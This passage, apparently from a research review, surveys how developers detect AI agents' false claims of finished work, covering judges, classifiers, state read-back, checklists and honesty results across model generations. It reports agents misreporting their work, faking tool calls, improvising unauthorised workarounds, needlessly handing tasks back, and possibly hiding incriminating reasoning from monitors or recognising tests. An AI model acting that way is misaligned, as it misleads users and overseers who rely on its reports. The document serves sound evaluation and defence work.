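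The judges read the runs in several settings. In some, they could not see the closing message or any of the agent's own words. In others, they received a checklist of five general questions or instructions to go through the run turn by turn. In the setting that gave them the most help, they also saw the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions.

The scores below are AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

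| Judge | Whole run | No closing message | General checklist | No agent text | Turn by turn | With task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | – |

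No setting exceeded 0.65. Even judges with the list of expected actions did little better than guessing.

Advani also trained three classifiers on runs with known outcomes. Two only count words and pairs of words, and the third is a neural network with 184 million parameters. All three scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on tasks that were not in their training data, and the neural network did no better than the word counters. The classifiers learn what failed conversations tend to look like, but they can't check whether a refund exists.

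Advani labelled the false successes by their closing phrases, so a classifier might only have relearned those phrases. This doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because a classifier trained without the closing messages still scored 0.92 on a random split of the runs, compared with 0.93 for one trained on those messages alone.

A company would use such a tool to choose which runs a person should review. The next table shows the share of false successes found and the share of flags that were correct, for one classifier and the best judge:

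| Runs flagged | Classifier: found | Classifier: correct flags | Judge: found | Judge: correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

The classifier and the judge are hard to compare directly because the percentages imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs, as in the benchmark itself, but about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of them. At the judge's error rates, it would find about 16% of the false successes in the classifier's mix of runs, and roughly one in nine of its flags would be correct. The classifier still does better, but the table makes the judge's flags look far more accurate than they would be in practice.

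The classifier's 72% may also be too high. It is consistent with the classifier's score of 0.94 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, so the classifier would probably find fewer false successes on new tasks.

The classifier takes about a millisecond per run and the judge about four seconds. But half of the classifier's flags at the 10% level were false alarms, so it can't replace the reviewer. It also depends on the vocabulary of its domain. When Advani trained classifiers on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the best score fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's score to between 0.79 and 0.83.

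### What misleads the judges

Advani concludes that confident wording leads judges to score runs as more successful. The best evidence is a comparison of false successes with honest failures. Both kinds of run failed, so a good judge would score them similarly, but three of the judges scored runs with honest wording 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to failure on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wording can't be the whole explanation. When Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the user's requests, the tool calls and their results, no judge scored above 0.61. The judges also had trouble working out from the calls whether the task was complete. The audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues suggests that some of the official grades the judges had to match were probably wrong too.

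Advani reports a similar gap on AppWorld, where the best judge scored 0.54 and the best classifier 0.95. This gap is weak evidence of how good the judges are, because all 200 runs had failed and the judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5. The classifier had learned to predict which failed runs would report success, but a developer can read that directly from the status the agent sends.

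### Comparing each claim with the record

Judges do much better when they have to find evidence for one claim at a time. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives a procedure in which the judge finds the tool call that would support the claim, confirms that it returned relevant data, and checks that the data supports what the agent said.

Yang and colleagues built a detector of this kind, FaithDetector, using GPT-6 Astra. Its instructions cover the kinds of false claim they had found in coding reports, such as overstated success and evidence from the wrong version. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. For comparison, they gave the same model the same records and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

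| | False or unsupported claims found | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% |
| Plain request | 60% | 79% |

In one report, the agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the difference, which the plain request missed. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file because nobody had looked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it.

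These results weaken the case against judges, but they don't overturn Advani's findings. Advani's judges were older models and had to decide whether a whole customer-service task had succeeded. Even the plain request did fairly well here, so much of the improvement may come from the newer model or the different task.

A log can also mislead, because it contains only what the agent asked to see. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, the agent ran a code checker but kept only the lines containing the word "Checked". The output showed that the tool had checked 236 files, and the agent reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same summary line can appear alongside errors.

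*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing an agent's claims against a record that the agent does not write. The harness's list of calls meets this standard, but the agent's notes don't. An agent can falsify a record it writes, as OpenAI's agents did when they faked tool calls in their transcripts.

### Reading the result back

A checker can read the system directly instead of relying on the agent's account. *StateAct* (2026), a design for agents that operate computers, starts a separate checker when the agent tries to finish. The checker receives the user's exact request and access to the machine, but none of the agent's messages. It has to find the saved result, such as the entry in the calendar's own data, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent made. If something is missing, the agent goes back to fix it, up to three times.

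The clearest measurements of read-back concern a related problem, in which a tool call takes effect but times out before the confirmation arrives. An agent that repeats the call may send Sarah the same email twice. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put a wrapper around each tool that reads the state before repeating an uncertain call. The wrapper classifies the call as done, not done or unknown. If the result is unknown, it waits and checks again.

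They tested it with a small Gemini model on two simulated office tasks, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level:

| Task | Faults | Success, no check | Success, with check | Duplicates, no check | Duplicates, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate a customer | medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate a customer | high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
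| Record an invoice | low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record an invoice | medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Record an invoice | high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The gains are large partly because the agent without the wrapper was an easy comparison to beat, since its prompt told it to repeat failed calls without checking anything. Most of the benefit seems to come from checking. In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for retrying without checking.

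Read-back can also give the wrong answer. Some systems take a moment to show a change, so an immediate read may miss a booking that went through. A check that only confirms a record exists will accept an incomplete one. For the meeting with Sarah, the check should compare the day, length and invited person with the request.

This wrapper would not have caught the missing booking, because it runs only after the agent makes a call. A check for omitted calls has to start from the user's request.

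### When the end state is right but the run is wrong

Suppose Sarah had already booked half an hour with the user on Thursday. The calendar would contain the right meeting, but the agent's claim to have booked it would be false. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the right result by breaking the rules or misinforming the user.

They ran three models four times on each airline and retail task in tau-bench. A judge based on GPT-5 then read every run, along with the company's policy and the correct answer. To count as clean, a successful run had to meet six conditions:

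- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- It described the policy correctly.
- Its claims about its own actions matched its calls.
- It reported data accurately.
- It respected the customer's wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

| Model | Retail successes | Clean retail successes | Airline successes | Clean airline successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
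| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

The share of successes that were corrupt ranged from about 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral on airline tasks. The extra conditions also changed the ranking of the models. In retail, Mistral beat Kimi on ordinary success but fell behind it on clean success. No model completed more than 24% of a domain's tasks cleanly in all four attempts.

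When Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt airline cases themselves, they agreed with the judge in 94% to 95% of them. That suggests the judge raised few false alarms, though it doesn't show how many violations it missed. This judge was given the correct answer and specific questions, which may be why it did much better than Advani's.

The label "corrupt" covers both minor and serious faults, from misstating a fare rule to issuing a refund the policy forbids. In the airline cases, false claims about the agent's own actions made up 19% of GPT-5's violations, 15% of Mistral's and 2% of Kimi's. GPT-5 repeatedly agreed to do something after the customer had confirmed it, then never made the tool call. Such a run can pass by accident. Occasionally the agent had no chance to act because the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message as the confirmation.

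### A checklist made before the agent acts

A harness can turn the request into a list of expected results before the agent starts. For the request about Sarah, the list might be:

1. The budget report has gone to Sarah's address in the company directory.
2. Thursday's calendar has a half-hour meeting with Sarah.
3. Nothing else has changed.

The third item comes from *Gecko* (2026), which has a model write such lists and includes a similar item whenever a request changes something. Writing the list first matters because a list written afterwards may describe what the agent did instead of what the user wanted. Unlike a plan, the list leaves the agent free to choose its steps.

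The harness should use the log or the final state to decide which items to tick off. *Omni-Workspace* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent keep its own list of requirements, which the harness includes in every later prompt. The paper reports better results at lower cost, but the method also removes old images and recordings from the prompt, so the gains may not come from the list. An agent can also mistakenly tick off a meeting it never booked.

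Other evidence for checklists is indirect. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) includes instructions that an automated optimiser produced for a newer version of tau2-bench. They tell the agent to keep a checklist of requested actions and compare it with the results before ending. Nobody has isolated the effect of that advice. Neither Advani's general checklist nor the list of expected actions helped the judges much, so it seems safer to have a program compare the list with the log wherever possible.

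The best measured result concerns a list of what the reply must contain. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, had eight models rewrite replies at 256 points in long projects. Another model counted factual errors and missing results by comparing each reply with the record:

| Version | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 1.41 |
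| Reminder that the user hasn't seen the work | 1.34 |
| List of what the reply must contain | 1.07 |
| Rewrite by a second model with the record | 1.13 |

The list required each reply to include an answer to the latest message, what the agent had done, the result, the next step and where to find the evidence. It made the replies more accurate, but it can't complete work the agent skipped.

### What checking costs

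The simplest option is to ask the agent to check its own work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on command-line tasks. After producing a complete solution, the agents checked it in 99.5% of runs but noticed only 61% of the wrong solutions. When they found no error, the solution was correct just 52% of the time, so an agent's report that it had checked its work was weak evidence of success on these tasks. When agents found a real error, they fixed it only about half the time.

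A separate checker does better for the money. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 designs with seven models on about 30 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks. The table gives the range of average gains for four groups of designs, in percentage points, and the cost relative to no added checking:

| Design | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench | Cost on Terminal-Bench |
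|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03 to 1.08 times |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90 to 1.12 times |
| Rejecting the agent's attempt to finish | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.60 to 1.76 times |
| A separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 times |

The critic was a cheaper model that could run its own tests on the agent's files but was not allowed to change the work. This restriction is sensible because checks can do damage. In one run, an agent told to verify its work deleted a repository to prepare for another test and then failed the task. An office agent that tests the calendar by creating a meeting might leave the meeting there.

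Read-back also takes programming time, because someone has to write down what each action should change. Mansoor and colleagues wrote their checks by hand for only two tasks. For common actions such as sending an email or booking a meeting, a developer can write the check once and reuse it.

### Training models to check and report

The same checks can supply rewards during training. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two training runs without them. In both, a tool blocked the delivery of some audio clips because the agent didn't yet have permission. One agent apologised for the error and the other claimed to have delivered the clips, but both received full reward because the grader checked only the final state.

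*CM2* (2026) splits the reward into separate items for whether the agent called the required tool, whether the tool returned the information and whether the final answer included it. An answer given without calling the tool would earn less than one based on a result the tool returned.

Training a model to check its work can raise the number of tasks it completes. Luo and colleagues had a small model produce a solution, then let a stronger model take over to test and repair it. The small model was trained only on the stronger model's part. Across three models, this raised success on Terminal-Bench by 10 to 17 points, 4 to 9 points more than training on the stronger model's complete runs. Luo and colleagues measured finished tasks, so the gain doesn't show that the models' reports became more truthful.

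There is less evidence on training models to report honestly. OpenAI rewarded models for admitting failure, which seems to have helped on some tasks but not others. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to predict whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support, and a training schedule that avoids this. Its experiments used small models on a synthetic task, a coding task and school mathematics, so it is unknown whether the method works for large models or office agents.

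### When there is no state to read

Some tasks don't change any stored data that could be checked afterwards. If an agent claims to have read 240 proofs, the best evidence available is the log of the files it opened. The log is also the best evidence when a user asks for information, such as whether Sarah is free on Thursday. A checker can look in the log for a calendar search and compare its result with the agent's answer.

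Other actions change something that the harness can't see. A sent-mail folder shows that a message left the user's account, and a log from the mail server can show that it was delivered, but neither shows that Sarah has read it. If an agent leaves a voicemail through an outside service, the agent's log may be the only record. A check should then return "unknown", and the agent should tell the user that it left a message but can't confirm that Sarah heard it.

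## How the failures differ across model generations

The choice of model partly determines how closely a developer needs to check an agent. In 2023 the best model failed half of the harder requests in a test of office assistants, while in 2026 the best models complete nearly every task in a similar test. The remaining mistakes are different in kind, and models' honesty has not improved as steadily as their planning.

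### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In *ToolTalk*, Farn and Shin (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as assistants with 28 tools for email, calendars, reminders and similar jobs. They wrote 28 easy conversations, which need a single tool call, and 50 hard ones, which need at least three. An assistant passes a conversation only if it makes every call on the reference list and takes no other action that changes something.

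GPT-3.5 passed 86% of the easy conversations and 26% of the hard ones, while GPT-4 passed 93% and 50%. But GPT-4 was no better at avoiding actions outside the reference list, which made up about a quarter of each model's actions in the hard conversations.

Farn and Shin sorted the failures into three types:

- **Premature calls.** The model acts before it has the information it needs. A user who says only "I want to create an event" may get one with invented details.
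- **Faulty planning.** The model leaves out a call or picks the wrong tool. This includes inventing an email address instead of looking it up, and changing the calendar without sending the message that the user also asked for.
- **Wrong arguments.** The model picks the right tool but gives it a wrong value, such as "2:00" for 2 p.m. when the tool expects "14:00".

The paper gives each type as a percentage of failed turns, which converts to these counts:

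| Type of failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Premature calls | 18 | 16 |
| Faulty planning | 36 | 21 |
| Wrong arguments | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 67 | 50 |

GPT-4 had 17 fewer failures, 15 of them because of better planning. By Farn and Shin's percentages, the number of wrong arguments didn't change, although they write that GPT-4 made fewer errors of every type.

Some failures labelled "faulty planning" come from trouble with the tools. A program assigned the label by comparing the calls with the reference list, which doesn't show why a call was missing. When Farn and Shin removed the tools' descriptions, GPT-4's planning failures rose from 21 to 41. The models often sent a badly formatted argument, got an error, sent it again in the same format and gave up, leaving the remaining calls undone.

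### From GPT-3.5 to o3

*ASPERA* (Coca, Gaynor and colleagues, 2025) covers the next two years. Its 250 tasks concern a company's calendar, staff and meeting rooms. The model writes one Python program for each task and gets one attempt, without seeing intermediate results. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 10.8% of the tasks, GPT-4o 45.3% and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, 80.1%.

The paper also divides each model's failures into three kinds. Multiplying those shares by the failure rates gives the outcomes as percentages of all tasks:

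| Outcome | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 45 | 80 | 75 |
| Program crashed | 21 | 2 | 10 |
| Program ran but did the wrong thing | 27 | 12 | 9 |
| Program handed the task back needlessly | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Between GPT-4o and o1, crashes almost disappeared, while programs that ran but did the wrong thing fell by only about half. One such program was supposed to move some meetings to the next day, but it copied them to the new day and left the originals in place. Because it didn't crash, there was no error to reveal the mistake.

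Newer models were no less likely to hand a task back to the user needlessly. For example, when a user asked o1 to schedule a party for 10 days before Christmas, it asked for another date because of a weekend rule that didn't apply.

o3 is newer than o1 but scored 5 points lower, mainly because it ignored an instruction. The prompt said not to import the assistant's own functions, and o3 often imported them anyway, which crashed the program. After Coca and colleagues corrected the import lines, o3 scored 81.3%, about the same as o1.

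A second test bears more directly on omitted calls. The model first read through the documentation and chose the functions it would need, instead of having the whole function library in its prompt. o1's score fell from 72.8% to 28.4% because it found only two thirds of the necessary functions. It chose the function that adds a calendar event in just 41% of the cases that called for it, even though it completed 66% of the tasks that used this function when the full library was in its prompt.

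### WorkBench in 2024 and 2026

The best single comparison of generations comes from Styles and Miller, who ran 24 models on WorkBench in the same harness, with a limit of 20 steps. These are their results for nine of the models, roughly in order of release and in percent. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Model | Tasks completed | Harmful side effects | Share of failures that did harm |
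|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.3 | 38.7 | 56 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61.3 | 22.3 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0 | 15.1 | 49 |
| GPT-5 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 83 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.0 | 18.1 | 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.4 | 18.8 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6 | 16.8 | 79 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9 | 3.9 | 76 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7 | 1.9 | 83 |

Newer models are not always better. GPT-5.1's completion rate was 24 percentage points lower than GPT-5's, and GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model tested to beat GPT-5. The 24-point gap is too large to be chance on 690 tasks. Different reasoning settings may explain part of it, since developers sometimes change the default between versions and the paper doesn't list the settings used.

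A model's size matters as well as its age. Mistral Small 4, a small model from 2026, left harmful side effects in 44.3% of its runs, more than GPT-3.5 Turbo. A company that picks a cheap recent model for its office agent may get more misdirected emails than it would have in 2023.

Styles and Miller conclude that capability and safety improve together. This is true when the weakest models in the table are compared with the strongest, but partly because a model that completes 97.7% of the tasks can do harm in at most 2.3%. The link is much weaker among mid-range models. GPT-4o did less harm than any of the seven models that completed between 70% and 79% of the tasks.

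The paper's own figures contradict its claim that the strongest agents "now fail almost entirely in harmless ways". Fable 5 failed about 16 of the 690 tasks, and about 13 of those failures had harmful side effects. GPT-4 failed far more often in 2024, but fewer than half of its failures did harm.

Although failures are now much rarer, each one is more likely to need cleaning up. A likely reason is that older agents often failed without doing anything, for example by writing a call in the wrong format. If a recent model nearly always acts, most of its mistakes will change something.

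### Which errors disappeared

The original WorkBench study listed GPT-4's six main sources of error. Styles and Miller checked each one in the best models of 2026:

| Error in 2024 | In 2026 |
|---|---|
| Not following the required format for actions | gone |
| Sending information to the wrong address | one case, by GPT-5.5 |
| Failing to find a free slot in the calendar | gone |
| Updating the wrong event | gone |
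| Misreading retrieved data | less common |
| Using search incorrectly | less common |

Training and software together removed the first error, since providers can now force a model's output to fit the required format. The next three happened when an agent acted without a proper lookup. They have nearly disappeared, which is the clearest evidence that models have learned to look things up before they act, at least with tools like these.

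The two remaining errors happen during or after the lookup. Most of WorkBench's search tools return at most five results, a limit included in their descriptions. When a search returns exactly five calendar events, a model may treat an incomplete list as complete and answer from it.

Misreading data can make an agent omit a required action or take one it shouldn't. In one task, the user wanted a new task and a meeting if the number of engaged users had grown faster than the average session duration. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the growth in users, 0%, with the session duration itself instead of its growth, decided that the condition was false and created neither. In another task, the user wanted a meeting with Dmitri if he had overdue tasks. Two of his tasks were due that day and so weren't yet overdue, but the model booked the meeting anyway.

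A checker that tests only for missing lookups would pass both runs. It would have to evaluate the condition itself to detect any error.

### How much of the gain comes from better models?

Published scores rose from 43% for GPT-4 in 2024 to 97.7% for Fable 5, but some of that 55-point gain is unrelated to better models.

The 2024 harness extracted each tool call from the model's text. Repeating the runs that had format errors raised GPT-4's score to 49%. The new harness avoids these errors by using each provider's built-in tool calling.

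Styles and Miller also corrected the benchmark, which raised GPT-4 from 49% to 57%. Some of the old tasks were unfair. Ten of them asked the agent to send an email and displayed each line break as the characters "\n", so an agent that copied the text exactly failed. Others asked the agent to assign work to whoever had the fewest tasks, which it couldn't do because the search returned only five tasks and no tool listed the staff.

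That leaves about 41 of the 55 points. GPT-4 Turbo's 61.3% in the new harness supports this estimate, since it is only a few points above GPT-4's corrected score.

Memorisation could account for some of the remaining gain. The tasks and answers have been public since 2024, there is no private set to compare them with, and Styles and Miller call their results an upper bound on real progress. But exposure to the answers is not enough for a high score, because several models from 2026 still did badly, including GPT-5.4-nano (48.6% of tasks completed) and Mistral Small 4 (38.3%). The sandbox is also simpler than a real office, where an inbox holds thousands of old messages and spam.

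Progress looks much smaller on some other benchmarks. In Chen and colleagues' study of wording, GPT-5.6-Terra passed 52.7% of the hard ToolTalk conversations in their original form, only slightly more than the 50% GPT-4 passed three years earlier.

ToolTalk's scoring may understate the newer model's ability, since it is hard to believe that planning has barely improved since GPT-4. A single extra action fails the whole conversation, and a program compares the wording of each message with a reference text, so a good message in different words could fail. If ToolTalk's answer key contains as many errors as WorkBench's did, the highest achievable score would be lower still. Anyone using ToolTalk to compare generations should read the failed conversations first.

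### Harder work

WorkBench no longer separates the best models very well, so harder tests are more informative. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well agents use a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a test of unwanted actions in email, messaging, sales and other workplace software. The instructions are deliberately ambiguous and the tasks include items that are easy to confuse, but every task can be completed safely. Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of runs and Astra in 3.4%. The rates for unauthorised messages to outsiders were 12.9% for Sol and 1.7% for Astra.

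OpenAI then added a simple written policy on when the model should ask the user for approval. Sol's overall rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%. The policy gave Sol, the older model, more than half of the improvement that a new generation brought. The comparison favours Astra somewhat, because OpenAI trained it to take care with such actions and to follow this kind of policy.

Newer models can still skip most of a task. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Mythos 5 had to search a collection of papers exhaustively but made one tool call, reported that there were no relevant papers and stopped. Anthropic used a method that turns the model's internal activity into short descriptions. These mentioned a token budget running out, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. Anthropic warns that the method can produce false descriptions, so the cause of the failure is uncertain.

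The best measurements of omission in recent models come from written plans. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) gave 20 models sets of ten to twelve documents about invented military crises. The models made no tool calls. Each had to write an analysis of the situation in no more than 3,000 words, and an LLM judge checked it against a list of points that experts considered necessary.

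For 16 of the models, the researchers also sorted the missed points by searching the judge's explanations for keywords. Omissions made up 54% to 66% of each model's missed points. About 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements, and the method couldn't classify 28%.

These narrow shares make the models look more alike than they are. Multiplying them by the share of points each model missed shows how much it actually left out. All the figures are percentages:

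| Model | Necessary points missed | Share of misses that were omissions | Necessary points omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 41 | 55 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47 | 54 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51 | 56 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | 56 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64 | 62 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68 | 66 | 45 |

Gemma left out twice as much as Muse Spark. Astra and Sol hardly differ, even though Astra did far better in OpenAI's workplace test.

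In one scenario, a paragraph in a document names seven governments that have offered help. Claude Opus 5 cited the paragraph three times but referred to the governments only as "willing regional partners". The phrase is accurate, but anyone contacting those governments would need their names. The models were also correct less often when they had to infer a point (33%) than when a document stated it (58%).

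Models made some of these omissions to stay within the 3,000-word limit. Without the limit, 18 of the 20 models scored higher, and Opus 5 moved from third place to first. A word limit doesn't explain why an agent fails to book a meeting, so these rates shouldn't be read as rates of omitted tool calls.

### Did honesty improve as well?

WorkBench doesn't grade an agent's replies, so it can't answer this question. The developers' own tests give a mixed picture.

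Anthropic gave its models records of coding work with obvious failures, such as failing tests or missing features, and asked for a summary. It designed the test partly to tempt the models into dishonesty. In every record, an earlier model had gone on to mislead the user, and some requests began with praise such as "Looks like you did a great job!" A summary counted as dishonest if it didn't mention the failures.

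Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Opus 4.8 did best, and Mythos 5 was slightly worse but much better than the rest. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a marketing firm's summary of the same system card, puts the new rate at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

This is a large improvement, but the test is fairly easy because the model only has to describe failures that are already in front of it, in work it didn't do itself. Fable 5 did much worse when it had to keep track of its own reading. In the file-review test by Smyth and colleagues, it falsely claimed a full review in 39% of its runs.

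On other tests, Mythos 5 was less honest than older Claude models. Anthropic wrote 500 prompts that ask a model with no tools to run code, read a file or query a database. Opus 4.8 pretended to have done so 5% of the time, compared with 13% for Mythos 5. Anthropic links the increase to a greater willingness to attempt an answer, which also helped Mythos 5 get more factual questions right.

Mythos 5 was also slightly more likely than Opus 4.8 to improvise a workaround when a computer task was impossible. For example, if a user asks an agent to forward an email that doesn't exist, the agent should report the problem. Anthropic looks for cases where the agent instead writes the missing email itself and sends it.

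Anthropic reports honesty problems in later Claude models too. It found that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often asserts something it knows to be false when a system prompt tells it to. It also found that Opus 5 gave a surprising number of confident answers when it was unsure. Neither finding concerns claims of finished work. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested were under no pressure to lie, so a model could do well on a pressure test and still overstate what it had read.

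OpenAI's figures point more clearly toward improvement. OpenAI looked for false reports of completed actions, checks or continuing work in coding tasks chosen because they tend to elicit dishonesty. GPT-5.6 Sol misled the user four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. The smaller GPT-6 models also improved on their predecessors. These ratios don't measure how often users encounter false reports, since ordinary tasks are less likely to elicit them.

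OpenAI simulated ordinary work by having GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol repeat about 50,000 coding tasks from its own staff, while a monitor flagged misconduct. The share of tasks with a minor flag fell from 19.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 14.8% with GPT-6 Sol. Deception and hidden uncertainty were among the categories that fell most.

The monitor judged each run by the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. The fall in flags for Astra, about half for serious misconduct, may therefore partly reflect less revealing reasoning. Tests based on the final message are less exposed to this problem.

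The second is that newer models more often recognise that they are being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed signs of this in 2.6% of the simulated tasks, GPT-6 Sol's in 4.8% and Astra's in 8.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which any of the three showed such signs, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, so recognising tests probably doesn't explain most of its improvement.

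Models that plan better aren't necessarily more honest. Fable 5 completes almost every WorkBench task but still makes false claims about long reviews, and Mythos 5 pretends to use missing tools more often than an older model does. Honesty seems to depend more on what the developer trains for than on how capable the model is.

False reports may also have become harder to spot. In 2023, Farn and Shin saw GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 make no tool call and announce that the task was done, which anyone could catch by glancing at the log. Yang and colleagues collected 339 false or unsupported claims from recent coding sessions. In the largest group, 110 claims, the model presented unfinished work as complete. In another 71, it said that the program would handle a situation that it didn't. The two studies cover different kinds of work, so they can't establish a trend.

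In one of those sessions, the agent did substantial work but still falsely reported that it had finished. The task was to let users choose a domain from a dropdown menu. The agent updated a form and the server code, the program compiled without errors, and the agent reported, "All changes are in place." But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes.
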